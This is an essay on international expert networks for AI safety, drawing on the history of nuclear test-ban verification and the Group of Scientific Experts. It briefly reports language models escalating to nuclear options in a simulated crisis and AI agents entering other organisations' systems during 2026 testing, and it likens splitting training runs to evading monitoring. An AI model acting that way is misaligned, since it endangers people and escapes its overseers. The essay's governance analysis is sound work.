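# International scientific expert networks for AI safety and the example of nuclear monitoring

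## What an expert network is and why nuclear monitoring serves as the model

An expert network is a lasting group of scientists from several countries who work together on technical questions to inform governments. Some networks review and report on existing research, while others design instruments, run trials or collect measurements continuously. In arms control, the usual example is the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), whose government-appointed members worked in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 on a system for detecting nuclear explosions. Several authors now propose a similar network for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

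Their proposals rest on the claim that scientists from rival states can do technical work together before their governments agree on anything, and that this work can make an agreement possible. The first part is fairly easy to show. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, cites the GSE, which began its work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It is much harder to establish whether that work helped bring about the treaty. The Cold War ended in the meantime, which might have made a treaty easier with or without seismologists, and the GSE worked, as Daley notes, within an existing arms-control infrastructure.

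### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A state that has promised not to test nuclear weapons might still set off a small one deep underground. The blast would send waves through the rock, as a small earthquake does, and distant seismometers (instruments that record ground motion) may pick up both. Telling them apart is a problem nearly as old as underground testing. The timeline in *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a keynote on the history of test-ban verification, runs from the first underground explosion, code-named Rainier, to the first meeting of experts in Geneva.

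Collecting the seismic records is *monitoring*, which means gathering technical evidence about an activity. *Verification* is using those records, perhaps together with satellite pictures or a visit to the site, to judge whether the state has kept its promise.

Every network of instruments has a *detection threshold*, the smallest event that it finds with a stated probability. A claim that a network "can detect" explosions of a certain size means little without that probability, because a network that finds nine in ten explosions of one size may find only half of those somewhat smaller. A network with a lower threshold also detects more earthquakes, because small earthquakes far outnumber large ones. Analysts will mistake some of these earthquakes for explosions, and each such mistake is a *false alarm*.

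False alarms can make a secret nuclear test hard to catch, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments record 1,000 small earthquakes a year in one country, and analysts mistake 1 percent of them for explosions but recognise a real explosion 90 percent of the time. In a year with one secret test, they can expect ten false alarms and, most likely, one true one. An alarm picked at random then has about one chance in twelve of being a real explosion. Inspectors could visit the sites, but every visit lets foreigners look around. If the state allows three visits a year and the inspectors choose at random among eleven alarms, their chance of catching the test is 0.9 × 3/11, or about 25 percent. With seven visits, it rises to about 57 percent.

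In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists had derived neither figure; each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. *Adequacy* is the political judgement that the remaining risk of undetected cheating is acceptable. Measurements of what instruments miss and how often analysts err can narrow the disagreement, but they cannot settle whether a one-in-four chance of exposure is enough. That chance might deter a government that fears disgrace but not one that badly wants to test.

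### Four jobs for a network

An expert network can do four different jobs. The mildest is to *assess the science* by setting out what researchers know and how firmly they know it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does this. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. There is some reason to think that such assessments matter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. This does not mean that shared understanding is enough to bring about progress.

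A network can also *develop and test methods*, as the GSE did. To do this, members have to run a procedure together and find out where it fails. They usually do so in a technical trial, a planned joint exercise after which the participants publish how the method performed.

*Collecting data* is an ongoing duty that requires stations, staff and a budget. States often prefer to do it themselves, using satellites and other sensors that arms-control treaties call national technical means. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, examined inspection under past treaties and found that provisions on national technical means appear mostly in treaties between two states.

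The remaining job is to *judge compliance*, which states have been most reluctant to hand over. According to AMC Insights, bilateral treaties leave inspection to the parties themselves 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution roughly ten times as often as bilateral ones, but still only 47.4 percent of the time. The explanation offered is that two states can inspect each other, while hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Even when an institution inspects, states can keep the power to decide whether anyone broke the treaty.

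In arguments about AI, it is easy to confuse the different jobs an expert body can do. A good record of testing methods does not entitle a body to judge anyone's compliance, and a respected scientific assessment contains no measurements of what a particular state is doing.

### How experts' beliefs reach governments

Political scientists have a theory of why governments listen to experts, based on the idea of an *epistemic community*. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for weighing evidence, and a practical project. For a nuclear test ban, these might be the conviction that the arms race endangers everyone, the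 belief that a ban would slow it, the standards of seismology, and the project of building a system to police the ban.

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government faces a problem it does not understand, often after a crisis has disrupted its habits, and cannot tell which policy would serve its interests. It turns to specialists, who explain what causes what, and this changes what officials think they want. If members of the expert community then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of the routine and can outlast the crisis. Officials in one state may then persuade those in another.

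Haas argues that experts in an epistemic community, unlike lobbies, would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Epistemic communities also differ from professions, whose members may share methods without sharing a political aim. The same can be true of expert networks, which are based on joint work. Scientists appointed by rival governments may agree on how to read a seismogram while disagreeing about whether a ban is desirable. A network can contain an epistemic community or grow into one, but it need not do either.

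*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), the study closest to the nuclear case, traces ideas about nuclear arms control from a group of American strategists and scientists to the American government, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Two features of this account complicate the theory. The community was national, so the shared understanding between the superpowers was a result of the process, not its starting point. It was also an alliance of several factions united against other schools of thought. *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* (Cross, 2013) hypothesises that more internally cohesive communities are more likely to have a high degree of influence on policy, but Adler's strategists had a great deal of influence with rather modest cohesion.

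Critics can object that the causation runs the other way, because governments know what they want and pick the experts who suit them. Haas grants much of this. Leaders sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, he writes, and they can blame the advisers if it goes wrong. But he adds that experts whom leaders call in for political reasons may still move policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind. In Adler's explanation, the American government selected one group's ideas from among several and made them its basis for negotiation. This is partly compatible with the objection, because the government made the choice, but the experts had developed the ideas it chose from.

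The objection is harder to apply to the Soviet side. The Soviet government had not chosen the American strategists, yet it signed a treaty that included their ideas. Soviet leaders may have had their own reasons for wanting a treaty. Evidence that experts have an effect of their own would have to be at least this strong. Better evidence would be a case in which scientists reached a finding that was awkward for the government that appointed them, and the government acted on it anyway.

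David Toke made a related criticism, arguing that Haas credits experts with too much influence at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, replied that Toke was perceptive about the uneasy relations between experts and other groups, but was wrong to read into the theory a claim that experts or their knowledge are superior. Haas says plainly that a community's consensus need not be true; it matters politically because the experts agree. He observes that when experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the issue.

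Haas accepts that the distribution of power among states strongly limits what experts can achieve. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the conclusion to the same collection, Adler and Haas (1992) write that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. Experts can make an agreement easier to reach and show that it would work. Daley similarly argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

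The definition's requirement of "recognised expertise" is also harder to apply to AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government-run AI project might govern itself, notes that what counts as expertise is far less settled in AI than in nuclear safety, especially for AI's large-scale risks. Governments may also defer to experts less than they once did. *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* (Haas, 2018) observes that governments still rely extensively on experts, but that expertise is increasingly contested.

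### What there would be to monitor in AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a military operation. Because a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, an agreement about frontier AI needs a measurable proxy for "most capable", or it will soon cover the wrong systems.

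The usual stand-in is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For common language models, engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A calculation of that size takes many chips, a building to house them and a large supply of electricity, which makes compute attractive as something to monitor. Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. It raises the same questions as seismic monitoring about how large an undeclared run the system must find, with what probability, and how soon.

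Compute measures effort. To learn what a model can do, testers use *model evaluation*, in which they give it tasks under controlled conditions and score the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models, long since superseded, act as national decision-makers in a simulated world. The models could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, although peaceful actions were more common. An evaluation like this can show that a behaviour occurs, but it is much weaker evidence that a behaviour does not occur, because other instructions or better tools might have brought it out. Evaluation therefore has its own version of a detection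 threshold, and nobody yet knows how to state it with a probability attached.

### Why the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, draw on that history partly because nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building verification together when the stakes were high. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) sorts this record into treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet and later American–Russian limits on arsenals, and bans on testing.

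Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts and warnings, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. It is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the GSE but a weaker reason to copy it because, as Hatz acknowledges, transferring a policy directly does require close similarity. Fujimoto and Benz themselves raise the most serious doubt, which is that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while AI has no equivalent yet for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

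In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich, who has written a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns against looking for blueprints in nuclear history. She writes that states chose the instruments against the spread of nuclear weapons that they were willing to agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones available. States could likewise reject a technically excellent AI monitoring system if they can't agree on it.

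The question became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) entered other organisations' systems during testing. Laboratories and scientists called for international oversight, some of them in an open letter that October. The GSE had two decades for its work, but Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need to work faster. He proposes short, revisable rounds of testing that might begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. Government agencies, laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would check what a candidate monitoring system detects, what confidential information it exposes and how quickly it gives warning.

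## The 1958 Conference of Experts and the test ban that failed

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a small nuclear device beneath the Nevada desert. The test, Rainier, had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and was the first whose radioactive products stayed entirely underground. The testers wanted to contain them because fallout alarmed the public and unfavourable winds had delayed tests by up to three weeks. But airborne debris was also one of the best ways to detect another country's test, and without it an underground explosion could be detected only by its seismic waves.

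A dispute over how far those waves carried began almost at once. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, first announced a maximum of 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording made in Alaska. The new figure was also misleading, because the Alaskan record for that day contained many other signals of similar size, and about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves like Rainier's. An analyst who did not already know when and where the bomb went off would have struggled to identify its signal.

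In April 1958 an American government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. The panel extrapolated from a single nuclear explosion. It also judged that a test ban would carry small risks and large political advantages for the United States, although none of its members were diplomats.

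### Seven weeks in Geneva

President Eisenhower then proposed that experts from both sides study detection together. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but soon agreed. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side expected a treaty to follow automatically, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the scientists would need no political guidance. The historian Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that politics still shaped the American delegation, whose three members were an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman.

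At the Conference of Experts, held from 1 July to 21 August 1958, a joint team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. To tell underground explosions from earthquakes, they relied on the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first drop at some stations. A clear drop at even one station would rule out an explosion.

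The smaller the explosions a network had to identify, the more stations it needed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, supplemented by existing seismic stations. Western experts replied that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own instruments. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events at one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet delegation would not accept.

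William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with an array of about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this system to identify 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to one kiloton. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 10 percent at five kilotons and above. Richards and Zavales say the Soviets estimated 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. The experts' joint report, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quoted that December, gave a range of 20 to 100, which included both estimates without resolving the difference.

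Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA later declassified, Scoville wrote that the Soviet side made large concessions by accepting the principle of inspection and 15 to 20 control posts on its own territory, each with 30 or more staff. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a system with gaps so that it could test in secret. Scoville thought the conference was evidence against this, because the Soviet delegates had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions.

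The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious unidentified event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member state.

### Two readings of the same explosions

Formal treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had carried out more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that the results undermined the Geneva report. They said Rainier's seismic magnitude had been overestimated. Explosions with weaker signals than expected are harder to identify because they resemble smaller earthquakes, which are more common. The first movement of the ground was also harder to read than the experts had assumed. The negotiators concluded that the system would reach its 90 percent mark at about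 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

Soviet, American and British scientists met over the new data in November and December 1959, as Technical Working Group 2. Barth reconstructs their argument from the verbatim records. Each side fitted a formula to the measurements, with *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons:

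- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas give almost the same magnitude at 20 kilotons, 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each full step down the magnitude scale, so the lower figure implies about three and a half times as many earthquakes that could be confused with a one-kiloton test. The American scientists put the worldwide number of such earthquakes at 25,000 a year. The Soviet scientists first said 7,400 and later 3,000.

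Much of the difference came from decisions about which measurements to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, a "shadow zone" where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the arriving waves, and this raised the average magnitude. The Americans insisted on using all the data, and their mathematician John Tukey said that almost any statistician would find Riznichenko's procedure peculiar. The Soviet delegation also objected that the American seismographs did not meet the specifications agreed in 1958, and the American chairman replied that no existing instrument met them.

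According to Barth, every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Yet he found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' instructions did not tell them to stress disagreement. The data were so sparse that competent people could defend either answer, and each delegation defended the one that suited its government's position. This was harder to deal with than deliberate distortion would have been. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached each delegation's views to its report separately.

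The American findings were awkward for Eisenhower, who wanted a ban, but he acted on them. In April 1959, after the first Hardtack results, he proposed banning only tests in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. This comes close to showing that experts changed a government's course, but the evidence is ambiguous because the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a ban from the start and could now cite the new data.

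### Muffling an explosion

Alongside the Hardtack data, which concerned honest mistakes, a theory emerged about how a state might cheat by hiding an underground test. Scientists at the RAND Corporation developed it at the suggestion of Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban. Their method, *cavity decoupling*, was to explode the bomb in a very large underground chamber.

In an ordinary underground test, the explosion presses directly on the surrounding rock, crushes it and drives it outwards, which sends strong waves through the ground. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and its pressure falls. The walls then flex and spring back without lasting deformation, and far less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Albert Latter, one of the theory's main authors, calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300.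 At that factor a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one of a single kiloton. (Splitting up a large AI training run to hide its size would be a comparable trick.)

In March 1959, an American panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner gave a less alarming estimate, that a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. Soviet scientists at first told the working group that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice. Bethe, who supported a ban, and Latter, who opposed one, had presented the theory to them together.

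Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed that decoupling weakened signals, though by a factor of less than 300. Building the cavity proved harder. In 1962 an American research project planned one for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons. The work was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not begun construction. A cheating state would have needed a far larger cavity for a bomb of several kilotons, and would have had to hide the digging. Romney nevertheless testified in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

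### Three inspections or seven

Because it was so unclear what the instruments could detect, the negotiators turned to the number of inspections. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold in March, but without an inspection quota and on condition that smaller tests stop too. American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the main site that the Soviet Union later developed in Kazakhstan, it turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons, so the threshold would have limited Soviet tests there much more tightly than the Americans believed.

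The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but research continued. The American programme Vela, which grew out of the Berkner panel's advice, sharply lowered estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that American experts had usually expected 60 to 100 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, and now expected 10 to 15. The 12 to 20 inspections the United States had earlier demanded would have covered all or almost all of them. But in March 1962 the United States had dropped the threshold in order to ban all tests, and without it the estimate was 50 to 75 events.

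The Americans lowered their demand to eight to ten inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, believing that an American ambassador had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the ambassador had mentioned only eight to ten. Jacobson and Stein add that the White House science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had privately told the Soviet delegation's former chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, that Washington could reduce its number if Moscow accepted the principle of inspection. This conversation between scientists may have made the misunderstanding worse. Khrushchev later said he had won over his Council of Ministers by telling them three inspections would secure a treaty, and that he felt betrayed.

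By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The Americans wanted to settle who would choose the sites and how large an area inspectors could search, while the Soviet side wanted to agree on the number of inspections first.

Neither number of inspections would have given much certainty. The Americans estimated that 50 to 75 events a year would go unidentified. If inspectors had chosen among these at random, they would have had a 4 to 6 percent chance of reaching a single secret test in three visits, and a 9 to 14 percent chance in seven. Real inspectors would have had better odds because they would have chosen more carefully.

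In July 1963 the governments gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no verification provisions because the parties assumed that their own national means of detection would suffice. Over the next three decades, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Was the obstacle political or scientific?

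Nancy Gallagher, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, on this history. She also directed an American government task force on the test-ban treaty in 2000–2001, according to her curriculum vitae (2026). In Daley's summary, she argues that technical evidence limits what anyone can plausibly claim about a monitoring system, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate and can exploit real uncertainty. Opponents of a ban assumed the easiest conditions for decoupling and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be and what a country would lose if caught cheating.

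*The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), similarly calls the adequacy of verification essentially political or subjective. AMC Insights scored the intensity of verification in many treaties and found that riskier subjects usually had stricter provisions, but that politics better explained the exceptions. This finding supports a broader claim about what states write into treaties, but only indirectly supports Gallagher's claim about how they judge the risk.

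The opposing reading is that seismology was not ready, and there is good evidence for it. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, an official American document of the period, stated that existing American equipment would almost certainly detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear. In December 1961, an American test in New Mexico, code-named Gnome, took place about 350 metres underground. Seismologists calculated its depth as around 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake, and they also misplaced it on the map. Under the Soviet Union's proposed rules, inspectors could not have visited the site.

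A reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiators. Researchers reported in 1963 that most of the earthquakes they studied produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of comparable strength. Further work turned this difference into a practical test. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China each year were indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, whereas Romney had told Congress to expect 100 to 500. If negotiators had known this in 1963, they might have considered three inspections more than enough.

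The science mattered, and a senator could reasonably have doubted the monitoring system in 1963. But unready science is a poor explanation for why governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although the Geneva network was never built. Governments had also accepted bans that were hard to verify. An American panel warned in 1962 that tests in space and in inland waters would be difficult to detect, and the 1963 treaty banned both anyway. Gallagher's argument explains this better than the state of seismology does, though governments may also have cared less about those tests because underground ones were more useful for developing weapons.

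The experience left American officials wary of sending scientists to negotiate separately. Jacobson and Stein write that policy-makers came to doubt whether scientists could work apolitically in such a charged setting. Soviet officials also had reason to be cautious, because their diplomats had been forced to retract positions that Soviet scientists took in a joint seismic research group. The 1958 and 1959 conferences gave scientists a few weeks to produce answers on which a treaty depended, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts would later have two decades to test its methods.

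## The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

By 1973 seismologists had been coming to Geneva for 15 years to advise disarmament negotiators. In 1969 SIPRI had published a study by seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. According to Console, who later served on the GSE for Italy, the study found that instruments could easily detect explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world, and those of one to ten kilotons in most regions. The study also sketched a worldwide network of 50 to 100 good stations, but nobody had the job of turning the sketch into a working design.

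### From occasional meetings to a standing group

The experts met again on 10 July 1973. Sweden and the United States each brought two papers, and Canada, Japan and Italy one each. The Americans outlined a research programme, and the Japanese used records from their Matsushiro observatory to compare earthquakes with explosions. Two young researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that meetings like this would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a group of experts to work together continuously, with a fixed agenda and a clear mandate from governments.

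In the spring of 1976, Sweden took the idea to the Geneva disarmament conference, then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. The Swedish delegate, Gustaf Hamilton, recalled a colleague's plea for a fresh start and then formally proposed a group of experts (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about whether anyone could verify a test ban, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the proposal as an attempt to make at least partial progress despite this.

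The government seismologist Peter Basham wrote in *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1976) that Canada gave the plan "belated and unenthusiastic support". He still favoured joining because Canadian stations already sent records to the United States, Britain, Sweden and the Soviet Union, so other countries would use Canadian data to police a ban whether or not Canada took part. By taking part, Canada could at least make sure that the data were accurate and have some influence on how others interpreted them. The most active option he costed needed three extra staff and $70,000 a year.

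On 22 July 1976 the conference set up the group, and its first session began 11 days later.

### What the experts could discuss

The conference asked the group to specify a monitoring system with three parts: a global network selected from existing and planned seismic stations; communication links; and centres to process and distribute the data. It also asked the group to consider the cost.

It is less clear whether the experts could judge if such a system would be good enough. The group's third report, *Letter Dated 9 March 1984 from the Chairman of the Ad Hoc Group* (Conference on Disarmament, 1984), reproduces the terms of reference that the conference adopted in August 1979 and still applied in 1991. The terms don't explicitly forbid the group from judging adequacy, but they don't ask it to either. The tasks are all technical, such as writing instructions for an experimental test and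 reviewing national research. Members behaved as if they weren't allowed to judge adequacy. In a confidential account for his government, *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, Basham (1977) wrote that using the data for verification was outside the terms of reference. The experts had never formally discussed it.

They could, however, calculate what a network would detect, and this reopened the question of adequacy. At the same meeting, the Soviet delegation asked for an extra calculation that assumed first-class instruments at every station, to show what a network could do in the most favourable conditions. Basham suspected that the Soviet Union wanted the most optimistic figures possible to support its position that national monitoring and data exchange were sufficient without inspections. The group agreed to the calculation, and Basham resolved to make sure the report included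 suitable warnings about it.

Estimating the size of explosions was even more sensitive. According to Basham's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977), the Americans had argued strongly at the first session that the group should not deal with the subject, so the experts moved it to an appendix. By August 1977 the appendix had lost its figures, its tables and its section on how the relation between magnitude and yield differed between the American and Soviet test sites. The difference mattered because a single worldwide formula would overstate the size of Soviet tests. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just begun negotiating a test ban, and the Swedish experts had decided not to press anything controversial.

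### Members and working methods

Any member state of the conference could appoint experts, and other states could join by invitation. Experts or representatives from 21 member states and six invited countries (Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Norway) attended at least one of the first four sessions. According to Console's attendance list, the Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania missed the first session. A Soviet expert took an active part in the second, however. By 1984 experts from 30 states had taken part, with China as an observer.

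Sweden provided both chairmen, Ulf Ericsson until his death in November 1982 and then Dahlman, whom the group elected unanimously. The scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, came from Norway, which was not then a member of the conference. He compiled the drafts, which was an influential job because the group had to agree on every line.

The group usually met twice a year, in late winter and in summer, for one or two weeks. It sent the conference a progress report after each session and a full report every few years. Members did most of the research at their national institutes, and workshops took place in Tokyo, Ottawa and elsewhere. The same people kept coming back. At least eight of those in a group photograph from March 1978, among them Dahlman, Ringdal, Basham, Console and the Bulgarian expert L. V. Hristoskov, are also in one from the final meeting in August 1996. The American Donald Springer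 gave a reception at his hotel once every session.

The group made decisions by consensus. For the third report, members submitted more than 200 national papers, which five study groups summarised. Ringdal used their summaries to write three successive drafts. The whole group endorsed the main text and the appendices that contained recommendations or instructions. Other appendices summarised national research and represented only the views of the countries concerned. These appendices were routine, unlike the separate statements of 1959, and they kept disagreement over a technical problem from holding up the rest of the group's work.

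Consensus also made the reports rather bland. Basham predicted in 1977 that the first report would contain nothing striking for seismologists, and noted that the experts had often compromised to avoid conflicting views. He was tempted to call the group's visibility its most important achievement, because two dozen seismologists from the East, the West and the non-aligned countries had talked at length for two years and reached a common view.

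### Measurements and waveforms

The group had to decide how much of each station's continuous record to share with other countries, and settled on two levels of data. *Level I* data are brief measurements of each signal a station detects, such as its arrival time, strength and dominant frequency. The group's first report, of March 1978, listed 8 measurements for a weak event and 52 for a strong one. Stations would send these routinely and with as little delay as possible. *Level II* data are mainly waveforms, the detailed records of ground motion. Stations would supply them only on request, for events of particular interest.

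The division made technical sense because the telex links of the 1970s carried only about 80 bits a second. In a 1991 trial, national centres sent about 500 megabytes of measurements and waveforms, which would have taken about 19 months to send over a single link of that speed. For Level I data, the group could use the telecommunication system of the World Meteorological Organization, which already linked weather services around the world. In many remote places, this was the only practical way to send data quickly.

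Waveforms were also politically harder to share. A country that sends only Level I data decides what its analysts measure, and everyone else has to trust their readings. With the waveforms, foreign analysts can repeat the measurements, try their own methods of telling explosions from earthquakes, and look for signals that the sender missed or left out. During the 1991 trial, analysts at the international centres found several hundred additional signals in waveforms requested from national centres. Nothing suggests that anyone had hidden these signals, but a government with something to hide would have had reason to worry about what foreign analysts might find in its waveforms.

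The Soviet Union was reluctant to share even sample seismograms. In February 1977 the American expert John Filson suggested, half seriously, that every country send copies of its seismograms to Basham, who would measure the background noise at each station in the same way. Basham recognised this as an attempt to obtain some Soviet records. The Soviet expert, I. P. Passetchnik, replied that it would be far too much work for Basham. Passetchnik promised a list of Soviet stations for the next meeting, but the other delegations understood him to mean that those stations would supply data only once there was a treaty. Other countries did not commit themselves to much either, since they could offer a station for consideration without promising to operate it for the network.

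The experts also disagreed about what an international data centre should do. The British expert H. I. S. Thirlaway proposed little more than an agency that located earthquakes and passed on other measurements. Canada wanted the centre to screen out obvious earthquakes as well. The Finnish and Norwegian experts seemed to have in mind a centre that would analyse all available data in detail and would itself verify the treaty. Basham thought they had not considered how verification would work in practice, because the American, Soviet and British governments all intended to judge suspicious events for themselves. By 1984 the group had agreed that its system would "assist States in their national verification" of a ban, which left the judgement to governments.

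They had also agreed that any waveform from a station in the network should be available, but only to government-authorised facilities that requested it through an international data centre. In August 1986, a year and a half after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union put forward its own proposal for exchanging Level II data.

### One data centre or several

In 1977 the Soviet delegation insisted on more than one international centre, including one in the Soviet Union. Several delegates said that one was enough for scientific and technical purposes. The Dutch expert added that a second centre would therefore be a political requirement, which was outside the group's remit. The Soviet side pointed out that the meteorological network had three main hubs, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The experts eventually presented the political demand as a technical one, proposing several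 centres "to achieve a reliability acceptable to all".

The experts could not easily agree on when to hold a full trial. Norway wanted one to start immediately and produce results before the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed a test with 45 to 50 stations and three data centres, but only after a treaty had entered into force. American and Japanese experts privately asked their Soviet colleagues whether they would take part any earlier and got no clear answer. The group therefore postponed the details. In 1978 and again in 1979 it recommended a comprehensive trial, and it was still recommending one in March 1984.

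### The three trials

The first trial, GSETT-1 (Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test), took place in the autumn of that year, from 15 October to 15 December according to North and Basham (1985) in *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)*. It was more modest than the comprehensive exercise the group had wanted. It was mainly the planned test described in the March report, of whether the weather network could carry Level I data. In the procedure Console describes, analysts read measurements off the seismograms by eye each day. Each country's national data centre compiled these into a bulletin in a standard format and sent it by telex to all the participants.

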